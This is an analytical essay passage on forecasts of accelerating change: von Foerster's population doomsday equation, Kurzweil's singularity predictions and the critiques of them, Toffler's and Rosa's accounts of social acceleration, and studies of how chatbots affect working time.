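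*Science* printed a batch of letters about the article, with its authors' reply, under the title *Doomsday* (Robertson, Bond and colleagues, 1961). According to MacEachern, the critics called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and the authors stood by both their mathematics and their conclusion. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists a second defence from 1962, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". A projection works out what follows if a trend continues, while a forecast claims that it will continue. The "if" under the 1960 title makes the article a projection, but elsewhere the authors say they can predict doomsday to within about ten years, which sounds like a forecast.

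Demographers objected that a population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). This is correct, but the doubling time on the curve stays above nine months until the spring of 2025, so the objection does not apply to the previous 64 years. Ediev's version is stronger because it relies on the number of children women can have. By 2020 the population on the curve grows by more than 14 per cent a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of humanity, so even if nobody died, each would have to give birth roughly every 21 months.

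The Week also quotes the statistician Harold Dorn, who wrote in *Science* in 1962 that events would discredit the forecast in record time, but he was very wrong about the timing.

### A good fit, then a break

In the table, the formula stands beside rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula, billions | World population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | just over 4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
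| 1993 | 5.5 | about 5.5 |
| 1997 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | just over 6 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | just under 8 |

The 1990 figure is the United Nations estimate that the mathematical biologist Cohen used in *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (1992), and the 1997 figure comes from Discover's *End of the Population Explosion?* (1997). For thirty years the formula's predictions were too low. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* called "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, while MacEachern estimates that it fell behind around 1993. The actual and predicted populations were so close by then that the disagreement hardly matters.

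Professional demographers did worse during much of this time. *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (Nautilus, 2026) quotes Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, as writing that they repeatedly underestimated growth in the 1960s and 1970s. Textbook writers cited the formula at face value, and in 1963 a witness from the chemical industry told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the formula showed why the world needed pesticides.

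From 1950 to 1974 the world population rose from 2.5 to 4 billion, or about 2 per cent a year, while the formula predicted growth of 1.6 per cent. The population reached 5 billion 13 years later, growing 1.7 per cent a year, while the formula predicted about 2.2 per cent. These two errors cancelled out around 1993, so the formula's total looked most accurate when its growth rate was already far off.

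The percentage growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, just after the article came out. Joel Cohen says in Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right," and adds that nobody knew it at the time.

### People, ideas and food

The coalition argument explains only loosely why a larger population should grow faster. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a more exact mechanism. Each person has some small chance of having a useful idea, so a larger population produces more ideas. Any number of people can use the same idea, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population. Kremer assumed, as Malthus had, that where most people live close to subsistence, the extra food from better technology leads to more people rather than richer ones. The population's growth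 rate is therefore also proportional to its size, which gives dN/dt = cN², where c is a constant. This is von Foerster's equation with k equal to 1.

Kremer also looked for evidence that did not depend on fitting one curve to world totals. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania off from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which could feed more people, should have advanced further by the time Europeans arrived from around 1500, and the four regions did rank in order of size. This is suggestive, but four regions are a small sample, and they differed in their crops and in the animals people could tame.

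In this loop, people produce ideas, ideas produce food, and food produces people. The last of these links broke. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, explains in Popular Science that modern population growth came mainly from falling death rates. Sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease kept more children alive, though women were not having many more children. This kind of growth runs out once nearly all children survive, because few deaths are left to prevent.

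Then birth rates fell too. Demographers call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition. It tends to accompany rising incomes, partly because children in cities must be fed but can't help on a farm, and partly because of women's education, paid work and access to contraception. The acceleration helped cause the fall in birth rates, because once output grew faster than parents could add to the population, people became richer and chose smaller families. Kremer's second link, from ideas to food, still held, but extra food no longer led to extra people.

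The birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is the cut von Foerster had asked for. Few governments imposed it. Ediev says people evidently had the peoplo-stat built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children. China's one-child policy and India's forced sterilisations in the 1970s came close to the control the article proposed, but Spears thinks birth rates there would probably have fallen anyway.

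It is also unlikely that the forecast failed because it frightened people into having fewer children. World population growth began to slow within a few years of von Foerster's article, too soon for a scientific journal article to have changed how many children people wanted in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Speakers at a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna on 13 November discussed forecasts that did fail because people acted on them, such as the alarming ones about acid rain and the ozone layer, which led governments to cut pollution (Hindustan Times, *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*, 2026).

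In 1997 Discover reported a study suggesting that the world's population might reach 10.6 billion but would probably never double again. United Nations demographers now expect around 10 billion people in 2100, according to Nautilus. In the first section, Johansen and Sornette took a singularity in a curve as the sign of an abrupt change of regime. A change of regime did follow the 1960 curve, but it began some sixty years before the predicted date and was so gradual that people using the curve took three decades to notice it.

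### A pattern taken for a law

In an essay published in *Science* in October 2026, Birchenall says he thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound, but that he mistook a temporary stage of demographic history for a timeless law. He writes that someone in 200 BCE who extended the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. That earlier growth also slowed, so the later break in the trend was not the first.

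He applies the same caution to people who now fear that humanity will die out for lack of births. If the whole world shrank as Japan does, by 0.77 per cent a year, he jokes, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. That date cannot come from the reported rate alone, because a steady decline of 0.77 per cent would still leave about two million people. His point still holds, since no one has any reason to think that birth rates will stay fixed for a thousand years.

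Ediev never thought the equation could work as a forecast, but he thinks its long agreement with the population record may reflect a real feedback between population, knowledge and survival. Both can be true, because a feedback loop can drive growth for centuries without any guarantee that it will continue. Spears says that specialists in 1960 already knew that the growth came from falling death rates. If so, they understood the mechanism better than von Foerster did and still made worse forecasts for about twenty years. A run of good predictions is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster has understood the cause.

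Birchenall extends his warning to AI, saying in Tiroler Tageszeitung that today's rates of progress may be real and important without leading inevitably to endless acceleration. This is hard to dispute as advice about extending curves, but the population case is a much weaker reason to expect AI progress to slow. Population growth slowed because parents had fewer children as they became more prosperous, and that would not slow a loop in which AI replaces people as the source of ideas, a possibility Alexander (2019) raised in *1960*. Something else would have to slow it, and the sign to look for is a falling growth rate, which in the case of population appeared about thirty years before the totals fell behind the equation's predictions.

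## Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with their machines

Population growth slowed because extra food stopped leading to extra children. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who built early machines for reading print aloud and recognising speech, thinks technological progress will not stall for long. He argues that whenever one method of making progress runs out, people find another. He expects progress to keep accelerating until people join their minds to their machines, and he calls that event the singularity.

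### One S-curve after another

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) described technology as a continuation of biological evolution. Each stage provides better tools for making the next, as when engineers use computers to design faster computers. Successful technologies also attract more money, which speeds progress further. He estimated that the rate of technical progress doubles about every ten years, so the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate.

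Kurzweil accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, rising steeply and levelling off as it nears its limits, but his claim was about a succession of such curves. He plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines and found that they spanned five technologies, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to integrated circuits. Each technology took over as the previous one neared its limits. The time it took for speed per $1,000 to double also fell, from three years before 1950 to two years by the 1960s and one year by 2001. He wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional chips would continue the trend.

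The forecast is weakest in assuming that a new technology will take over when the current one reaches its limits. Competition gives engineers a strong reason to look for a successor, but it cannot guarantee that one is physically possible, and there have been only four such transitions to judge from. Kurzweil replied that evolution draws on two resources that hardly run out, its own accumulated order and the variety of its surroundings. He granted that matter and energy set a final limit, but put it a couple of centuries away.

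### What he expects to happen to people

Kurzweil has predicted for about two decades that a computer will match human intelligence by 2029, which he tests by whether it can pass for a person in a text conversation, and that the singularity will follow around 2045. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). He expects that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. By 2045, he expects this to have extended their minds many millions-fold, with AI as an extension of people and not their competitor.

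The connection would depend mainly on nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell that would enter the brain through its capillaries. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, also reports Kurzweil's forecast that by the end of this decade programmers will build lifelike digital copies of particular people from their messages, photographs and videos. He calls such a copy "You 2".

Since the merger *is* the singularity on this definition, the executives who announced its arrival in 2026 spoke too soon, as Marcus pointed out.

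Kurzweil's timetable leaves about sixteen years between machines matching people and people fully merging with them. During that time machine intelligence would presumably keep improving while most human brains stayed as they are. His hope that people will take part in the change therefore depends on the slower technology, the one that merges people with machines. He admits that failing to handle the dangers along the way would put human survival in question.

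### Fast growth that never reaches infinity

Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor, borrowed from black holes, for a change too great for present human intelligence to understand. He does not mean that any rate becomes infinite, and his equations are consistent with that.

Kurzweil assumed that the computing speed a fixed sum buys (V) is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers (W). He also assumed that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the total computing in use, N × V, where N is the money spent on computing.

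- If spending stays constant, then dW/dt = cW, where c is a constant, and growth is exponential.
- If spending itself grows exponentially, as N = e^(gt), then dW/dt = c·e^(gt)·W. The solution is W = W₀·exp[(c/g)(e^(gt) − 1)], an exponential with another exponential in its exponent. This is doubly exponential growth, which stays finite at every date.

The solution printed in the 2001 essay mistakenly raises an exponential to a power proportional to t, so the exponent grows only as t². The equation itself supports the stronger growth that Kurzweil claimed.

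Moravec, the roboticist whose hardware estimates Vinge used, supposed in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999) that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, so that V = e^W, where V is speed and W is knowledge. If computers produce all the new knowledge, dW/dt = e^W. Starting from W = 0, this gives V = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Kurzweil got a different kind of curve because he assumed that each new piece of knowledge adds to speed. But he wrote in the same essay that innovations generally multiply, and called his own choice conservative, so Moravec's assumption is the more natural one by Kurzweil's own account of invention.

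In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil preferred the equation dA/dt = kA log A, which gives doubly exponential growth. Ord, who reached the same equation before discovering the exchange, shows that it could arise if A is the number of AI researchers at work and each one's contribution grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil thought it more plausible than formulas that reach infinity, since he could not see how a finite world would yield infinite knowledge. According to *singularity as phase transition* (2011), an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* also derives formulas with an infinity, which he dismisses there on the same grounds.

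Kurzweil is surely right that knowledge cannot become infinite, but this does not show that growth follows A log A along the way. A process could closely track one of Moravec's curves for years and depart from it only near some limit. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue*, Kurzweil also speculates that a civilisation able to create and settle other universes might push its intelligence past any finite level.

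### How his predictions have done

In 2010 Kurzweil assessed 147 of his own predictions for 2009, taken from his 1999 book, and judged 127 of them (86 per cent) correct or essentially correct. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) contrasts this score with much lower independent estimates. The best known of these came from Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, who split the same predictions into separate statements and asked volunteers to rate them. They rated a little over two in five true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions, the volunteers judged more than half of them wrong.

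Much of the disagreement over Kurzweil's record comes from what counts as a correct forecast. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, Kurzweil forecast that "by 2009, computers will disappear", with displays written onto the retina, fully immersive virtual reality and fast wireless connections everywhere. A generous marker could give him credit for laboratory prototypes and the spread of mobile internet, while a stricter one would note that people were still using laptops in 2009. *Halfway to the Singularity*, a review of the 2005 forecasts, rates him higher on the direction of change than on its long-range timing, and lower still on how readily people would adopt it.

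His figures for computing are easier to check. He put the raw power of a brain at 20 million billion calculations per second and expected supercomputers to reach it by 2010. They did so in 2012. He expected $1,000 to buy the same power by about 2023, using a formula fitted to twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

Between 2005 and 2023 this formula rises about 220,000-fold. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, a doubling every sixteen months. At that pace, the twentyfold shortfall amounts to a delay of under six years. But the doubling time had been one year in 2001 and should have kept shrinking. By his own figures, computing has grown exponentially since then, but without the double exponential growth that made his law distinctive.

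Kurzweil did much better on AI itself. In 2001 he wrote that by the century's second decade computers would read and model what they had read, and that people could then have them read the world's literature. That is a fair description of how companies train language models. In January 2026, *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, reported that most leading AI researchers expected the remaining obstacles to human-level AI to be overcome within a decade, if not much sooner. In 2005 many critics dismissed his date of 2029 for human-level AI, but it is now an ordinary forecast.

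Kurzweil's forecast of a merger has no track record comparable to that of his AI forecasts. He thought the most promising route to machine intelligence was to scan a living brain from inside with billions of nanobots, which he expected by 2030. AI arrived without nanobots, so its success is little evidence that they are coming.

### Modis and the bending curve

One of Kurzweil's best-known charts plots milestones from the Big Bang to the internet and shows them getting closer together. The physicist Theodore Modis had collected the data, which came from several lists of milestones, and he explained how weak they were in *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006). One list consisted of his own guesses, he had supplied the dates for another, and a third came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted for a class. Kurzweil then added the average of thirteen of the lists as another source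 and referred to fifteen independent sources.

Modis also suspected that lists of milestones crowd toward the present because of memory. People remember recent events better than distant ones, so any list thins out as it goes back, whether or not history has accelerated. An acquaintance once told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the internet. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he wondered whether anyone would remember Facebook, or even the internet, in a thousand years.

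Taken literally, the chart conflicts with Kurzweil's law. Each interval between recent milestones is roughly half the one before, like the intervals between doublings in Solomonoff's toy model. Modis calculated that this pattern would produce a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. Kurzweil cannot accept that extrapolation because he denies that change will become infinite and dates the singularity to 2045, and 2022 has passed without milestones arriving at that rate. The lists of milestones also fit other curves. Modis drew an S-curve through them, and *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* treats them as a mathematical singularity.

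Modis's main argument is that nothing real grows exponentially for ever. In an S-curve, growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that is left, so it looks exponential at first and then bends. He inferred from cases such as American oil production that a trend begins to have a serious effect on society when it has reached about a tenth of its full growth. Anyone who places the present at the "knee" of the curve, as Kurzweil does, should therefore expect perhaps a further tenfold rise. In 2006 Modis had allowed a hundredfold rise. Even with that allowance, starting from the computing power that Kurzweil's graph gives for 2045, the final ceiling would be below 10²⁵ operations a second, while Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ or more.

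Modis's argument depends on estimating the ceiling correctly, and his own estimates show how hard that is. In 2012 he wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of Americans and would stop for the time being at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and the European Union. Today more than nine in ten Americans are online, as are well over half the people elsewhere. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to rise less than eightfold, but the Intel processor he mentioned had 3.1 billion and Apple's M2 Max of 2023 has 67 billion. He also fitted S-curves to world population, and got a ceiling of 9 billion from the data since 1900 but 1,750 billion from the data since the time of Christ. An S-curve fitted early is therefore almost no guide to where the bend will come, and Kurzweil's chain of successive technologies described chips and the internet better.

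In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis took it as evidence for his view that none of the milestones the exponential trend predicted for 2008, 2015 and 2018 had appeared. His S-curve puts the next milestone around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and biology. But his claim that none appeared depends on which events count as milestones, the same weakness he had exposed in Kurzweil's chart. An enthusiast could easily count the smartphone and deep learning.

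### Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed a different step in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*, written with the computer scientist Mark Greaves. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out his argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that to get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build an equivalent from scratch. Allen thought that science would have to speed up massively to understand the brain by 2045, and he expected it to slow down instead. The deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. He called this slowing effect the complexity brake.

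Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that month. He argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than the finished brain, because it has to fit into the genome. In 2001 he had put the genome at about a billion bytes, or about 100 million without its repetitions, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. Most of an adult brain's complexity comes from experience. He added that algorithms had also improved, in some cases more than hardware.

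Both men were partly right. Engineers have since built systems with a fairly simple design that acquire their complexity from data, much as Kurzweil's genome argument suggests is possible. They did it without first understanding the brain, so the brake did little to slow them. It may still slow the merger, though, because engineers would need to know in detail what the neocortex's natural layers do before they could extend it with artificial ones.

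### Cheaper computing and ordinary output

Kurzweil's forecast also depends on faster computing changing the rest of life. The Australian economist John Quiggin doubted this in a 2005 review of *The Singularity Is Near*, arguing that cheaper computing need not raise output in proportion. He republished the review in October 2026 as "The Singularity has been postponed".

Very rapid growth in computing can produce only modest growth in the economy as a whole. By a standard rule of thumb, if computing makes up a steady 5 per cent of the cost of everything an economy produces, ten times as much computing raises output by about 12 per cent, and 11,200 times as much raises it by about 60 per cent. Spread over the eighteen years from 2005 to 2023, a 60 per cent rise is about 2.6 per cent a year. The calculation fails if computers begin to do most kinds of work, because their share of costs would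 no longer stay small. Economists' models of automation start from that possibility.

The record so far favours Quiggin. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year, and that recessions would be shallow and short. FAI found that between 2002 and 2024 growth passed 3.5 per cent only in 2004, at the start of a housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The deepest recession since the 1930s came between those years. Annualised growth also exceeded 3.5 per cent in two quarters of 2025, but single quarters like that are not unusual.

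Kurzweil argues that statisticians miss most of the gain. In 1963 his university paid $3.1 million for a computer, and the full price counted as economic activity. A smartphone hundreds of thousands of times more powerful counts for a few hundred dollars, and many online services count for almost nothing because they are free. He has a point, and welfare may well have grown faster than measured output. Still, FAI prefers a simpler explanation, that each further tenfold gain in computing is worth less to the buyer than the last. On either explanation, people in 2024 were doing much the same things with better devices, so computing had at most sped up human affairs.

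### Heirs or replacements

Moravec warmly welcomed the idea that machines would take over from people. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he presented intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. Parents do not hope that their children will be copies of them, and they accept that their children will one day outgrow and replace them. People most want to hand on knowledge, skill and culture, and for thousands of years they have passed on much of this through teaching rather than genes. If machines inherit these things and develop them further than biological humans could, Moravec thought, humanity could retire as a proud parent does.

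Kurzweil is more hopeful for people now alive, since he expects them to become the successors. He wrote in 2001 that civilisation would "remain human", and in many ways become more human, because the new minds would grow out of human ones. His forecast resembles Vinge's best case, but he does not share Vinge's regret at what people might lose.

The same essay gives the best argument against assuming that people would survive such a merger. Suppose a machine scans Kurzweil's brain while he sleeps and builds an exact copy. The copy remembers growing up in Queens and believes it is Kurzweil, but the man in the bed is still there and would not agree to die because a copy exists. Now suppose surgeons replace his neurons a few at a time with artificial ones. At every step he feels like himself and his friends agree, yet the outcome is the same as copying him and destroying the original. But the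 body also constantly replaces its own particles, and nobody regards that as death. Kurzweil left the puzzle open. A civilisation's books, laws and jokes might therefore continue without a break even though all its original members had died.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of such hopes, raises an objection that applies even if the puzzle has a favorable solution. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as a success for "a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Torres writes that nearly all of the 8.3 billion people alive do not want digital successors to take over. Nobody has polled them all, but the enthusiasts are very likely few. Some enthusiasts answer that others would change their minds if they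 understood the offer. Torres finds this highly dubious, because most people do not want to live as software or hand power to machines. Advocates have also thought too little about how the transition would happen, and Torres asks whether it might lead to war.

As this objection shows, the comparison with children is flawed, because parents decide only for their own family, while a small group that builds successors to the species decides for everyone. Moravec could reply that no generation has asked the whole world's permission before changing it. That is true of printing and the steam engine, but neither replaced humanity.

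In Kurzweil's forecast, each person could choose whether to merge with machines, but those who declined would still live in a world run by those who had merged. He expects superhuman minds to serve the unenhanced as "transcendent servants", using only a trivial part of their power to satisfy every wish. But he also says that, for unenhanced people, technology would literally get out of control. Their comfort would depend on the continued goodwill of those who had merged, which Kurzweil expects but does not explain how to secure.

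## Toffler and Rosa on a faster pace of life

Kurzweil thinks people will have to merge with their machines to keep up with them. In 1970, the American writer Alvin Toffler thought that many people were already failing to keep up with the pace of change. Neither his forecast nor the more careful theory that the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa published in 2005 depends on a superhuman mind. In both accounts, human life continues but speeds up, and the speed itself harms people.

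### Too much change in too short a time

Toffler coined the term "future shock" in a 1965 magazine article and made it the title of a 1970 bestseller. *Future Shock* defined it as the stress and disorientation people suffer when they go through too much change in too short a time. He modelled it on culture shock, the confusion of a traveller in a country where yes may mean no and a "fixed price" is negotiable. But he thought future shock was much worse because, unlike the traveller, a person whose own society has changed cannot go home.

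Toffler complained that most research on change covered where it was taking people but not how fast. He argued that the pace does harm of its own, which grows with the gap between how fast people's surroundings change and how fast people can respond. This gap is much like the Sienickis' gap between AI capabilities and control. Toffler expected millions of people to become less and less able to deal rationally with their surroundings. Unless people learned to control the rate of change, he wrote, they faced a "massive adaptational breakdown".

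To show how unusual the times were, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into about 800 lifetimes of 62 years each, 650 of which people spent in caves. This comparison does not measure how much any one person has to adjust. Toffler admitted that his evidence of harm rested partly on anecdotes and expert opinion, and added that a theory need not be right to be useful. He called future shock a real sickness, though he noted that no medical index listed it. He took malaise, irrationality and violence as its early signs, but these have so many other causes that almost any unhappy decade would seem to support his theory.

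Later writers disagree about Toffler's prediction of future shock. Colvin (2017), in *The Shockingly Prescient 1970 Social Theory That Explains the World Right Now*, wrote that future shock had arguably become the dominant force in society. Gioia, in *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock*, wrote that the exact opposite happened. Gioia also objects that the upheavals of the 1960s came from people, not machines. That objection is partly unfair, since Toffler wrote whole chapters on marriage, friendship and subcultures, but he did treat technology as the driving force behind changes in them.

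Railway history is a better test of whether speed makes people ill. Early passengers often felt sick as the landscape rushed past. Over time they learned to look into the distance, and people now find train travel restful. Distress at a new speed therefore does not show that people have reached their limit. Toffler could still be right if the next change comes before people have got used to the last one.

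### Rosa's three accelerations

In a chapter of his main book, Rosa, in *What Is Social Acceleration?*, defines acceleration as an increase in quantity per unit of time. He thinks earlier writers went wrong by running together three kinds of it:

- Technical acceleration is the deliberate speeding up of processes that have a goal, such as transport, communication and production. Top travelling speeds rose from about 15 kilometres an hour to well over 1,000, even without counting spacecraft.
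- The acceleration of social change means that experience goes out of date sooner. Rosa calls this a "contraction of the present", where the present is the period in which what people have learned still tells them what to expect.
- The acceleration of the pace of life means that people do or experience more in a day. They may act faster, cut the pauses between activities, or do several things at once.

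The contraction of the present is easiest to see in work. Zantvoort, a philosopher who has written on Rosa, explains that until about 1800 a son usually took over his father's trade, so change took several generations. From then until about 1970, a man could choose his occupation but generally kept it for life. Now people change jobs, and even professions, several times during their working lives.

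Critical-Theory's *Hartmut Rosa’s ‘Social Acceleration,’ Reviewed* describes how each kind of acceleration feeds the next. New technology changes how people work and deal with one another. Their skills and contacts then lose value sooner, so they have to fit more into each day to avoid falling behind. This leaves them short of time, so they want faster tools, and the cycle repeats.

According to Carrigan (2014), Rosa thinks outside forces started this circle and keep driving it. One is economic, since time is money in a competitive market. Another is cultural. As Barker (2013) explains it in *Book Review*, people who no longer count on eternal life try to get as much as possible out of this one, and living faster looks like a way to do so.

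Rosa admits that social change is the weakest part of the circle. Speeds and output are easy to measure, but sociologists do not agree on how to measure social change, so they cannot show that it has sped up. He also insists that no kind of acceleration logically implies another. Whether they drive one another is a question of fact, and the most familiar example is the shortage of time.

### Why time-saving tools leave people short of time

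Faster tools would give people free time if they did no more than before. The total time a task takes is the number of times people do it multiplied by how long each one takes, so people save time only if the number grows more slowly than the speed. Rosa's example is e-mail. Suppose someone used to spend an hour a day writing five letters at twelve minutes each, and an e-mail takes six minutes. They would save time only if they wrote fewer than ten e-mails a day.

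| Messages a day | Minutes each | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 letters | 12 | 1 hour |
| 5 e-mails | 6 | half an hour |
| 10 e-mails | 6 | 1 hour |
| 20 e-mails | 6 | 2 hours |

Writing four times as many messages at twice the speed takes twice as long, and travelling three times as far at twice the speed takes 50% longer.

Rosa attributes the pressure to write more e-mails to other people's expectations, since the technology allows someone to write twenty messages but does not force anyone to. A letter might have been answered in a fortnight, whereas an e-mail sent in the morning may be answered by nightfall, and that answer then needs a reply. Anyone who keeps to the old pace misses decisions that others have already made, so one person can do little to reclaim the time that the technology saved.

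His evidence from the home is weaker. In an American survey of 2,406 people in 1975, people with a dishwasher spent one minute a day more at home than people without one, and people with a laundry machine spent four minutes more. Rosa takes this to mean that households used up the saved time by doing more. But people with large families have more reason to buy a washing machine, and they would spend more time at home even without one. A fairer test would follow the same households before and after the purchase.

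John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey, the sociologists who reported those figures, thought that time saved and extra activity roughly cancelled out. By Rosa's definitions, that would leave the pace of life unchanged, yet people told Robinson and Godbey it was rising. The two concluded that the shortage of time was mostly a matter of perception. Rosa replied that people may spend the same hours on housework but cook and vacuum at once, which ordinary time diaries can easily miss.

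### High speed and standstill

Rosa's most ambitious claim is that a society can keep speeding up and lose its direction. In an earlier period, he argues, slow-changing institutions made fast progress possible. Stable laws, predictable careers and a reliable state let a firm invest for twenty years and a student train for a lifelong profession. He thinks acceleration has now outgrown these institutions and begun to erode them.

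Democracy takes time because people must hear the arguments, form majorities and revise bills. Rosa, Dörre and Lessenich (2017), in *Appropriation, Activation and Acceleration*, argue that this process cannot be sped up at will, and perhaps not at all. Markets and technology change faster, so politicians end up reacting to things that have already happened. Individuals likewise stop planning their lives and, in Zantvoort's summary, "surf" the waves of change. Damage's *From ADHD to Let Me Be* describes the resulting feeling, which Rosa calls "frenetic standstill", that nothing stays as it is for long yet nothing essential changes.

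The economy keeps people from slowing down. Rosa and colleagues compare capitalism to a bicycle that is steady at speed and falls over when it stops. Without growth, firms close, jobs disappear and tax revenue shrinks, so a country must produce more each year just to stay as it is. They believe this cannot last, because there are limits to what nature and people's minds can bear. For them, the only open question is whether it will stop "by design or by (natural or social) disaster".

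Rosa's standstill is closest to loss of control among the four kinds of end. People survive, and may be rich, but can't change where their society is going. No machine or dictator is in charge, though. Each person and each government keeps up with a speed that all the others set. The contracting present adds a mild form of the world that people can no longer predict. Rosa measures the loss against what he calls the project of modernity, the hope that people would decide for themselves, alone and together, how to live. If that hope is part of human affairs "as we know them", Ulam's phrase fits Rosa's standstill quite well, even without superhuman intelligence.

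But the Sienickis' strict definition also requires that people have no realistic way to regain their influence, and Rosa has not shown this. Governments agreed to protect the ozone layer in 1987, well into the period when he thinks politics was losing control, and in 2020 they grounded most of the world's airliners within weeks because of a virus. Both were responses to a clear danger, so Rosa may still be right about problems that build up slowly and have no obvious culprit.

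Rosa's remedies include a basic income and democratic control of the economy, but Zantvoort asks how a paralysed political system could bring them about. If it can, the standstill Rosa describes was never complete. Barker similarly worries that the theory leaves modern people struggling forever against their own speed with no way to win.

### Who is rushed

Judy Wajcman, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, doubts that everyone's life is speeding up in the same way. Wajcman (2008) objected in *Life in the fast lane?* that social theorists tend to assume a faster pace of life without checking the research. She found that being pressed for time has several dimensions, and that devices such as the mobile phone do more than speed things up. Her 2015 book *Pressed for Time* starts from the common complaint about inventions that were supposed to free people's time (LSE's *Book Review*,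 2015). According to the summary on Schweitzer Online, she argues that people feel rushed because of priorities they set themselves, in a culture that admires busyness.

Wajcman and Rosa agree that machines do not compel anyone to hurry, but they disagree about who could stop hurrying. A junior employee does not decide how soon the office expects a reply, though Wajcman's phrase "priorities we set" makes this sound like something a person could change. Her case is stronger on differences between groups. If technology were the main cause, people with the same devices should be about equally rushed, but she finds that working patterns, family arrangements and parenting all affect who is rushed.

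Time diaries, in which people record their days, support her. The economists Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst (2007) compared American diaries from 1965 to 2003 and found that average leisure had grown by roughly six to nine hours a week for men and four to eight for women. Less educated people gained the most. Yet over much of the same period, the share of Americans who said in Robinson's surveys that they always felt rushed rose from about a quarter to well over a third.

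Part of the explanation is that averages hide differences between households. The sociologists Jerry Jacobs and Kathleen Gerson found that American married couples together did about 53 hours of paid work a week in 1970 and about 63 in 2000, mainly because more wives had jobs. Two working parents can be exhausted while retired people and the less educated have more free time than their predecessors did. The parents' rush comes from who works and who looks after the children, and faster computers neither cause nor relieve it. Rosa could fairly answer that time diaries measure hours and not how much people do in them, but that makes his claim harder to test.

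### Chatbots and the working day

Rosa cites well-known figures on how quickly inventions spread. Radio took 38 years to reach 50 million listeners, television took 13 years to reach the same number of viewers, and the internet took barely four to reach 50 million connections. Chatbots spread faster still. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. By July 2025, about 700 million people used it every week, roughly a tenth of the world's adults.

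The comparison makes the trend look steeper than it is. The count for radio starts at its invention, while the count for ChatGPT starts at its release, decades after the first neural networks. Early radio listeners also had to buy or build a set, whereas ChatGPT's users already owned a phone or computer. Quick sign-ups are not social change in Rosa's sense, which requires people's habits and relationships to shift. Firms and public institutions tend to take longer to reorganise around a new tool than people take to try it.

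Field studies of AI at work allow a direct test of Rosa's arithmetic. In an experiment with 7,137 people at 66 firms, Eleanor Dillon and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, gave randomly chosen workers an AI assistant for e-mail, meetings and writing. After three months, those who used it spent two hours a week less on e-mail and did less work outside normal hours. They found no change in the amount or mix of people's tasks. The tool did save time, at least for six months and while many colleagues did not have it.

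The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) studied ordinary chatbot use in Denmark by surveying 25,000 workers in eleven occupations and linking their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time, or an hour a week, and most said they used it for other work. Neither recorded hours nor earnings changed noticeably. Chatbots also created new tasks, including for people who did not use them. Teachers, for example, had to check whether pupils had written their own homework.

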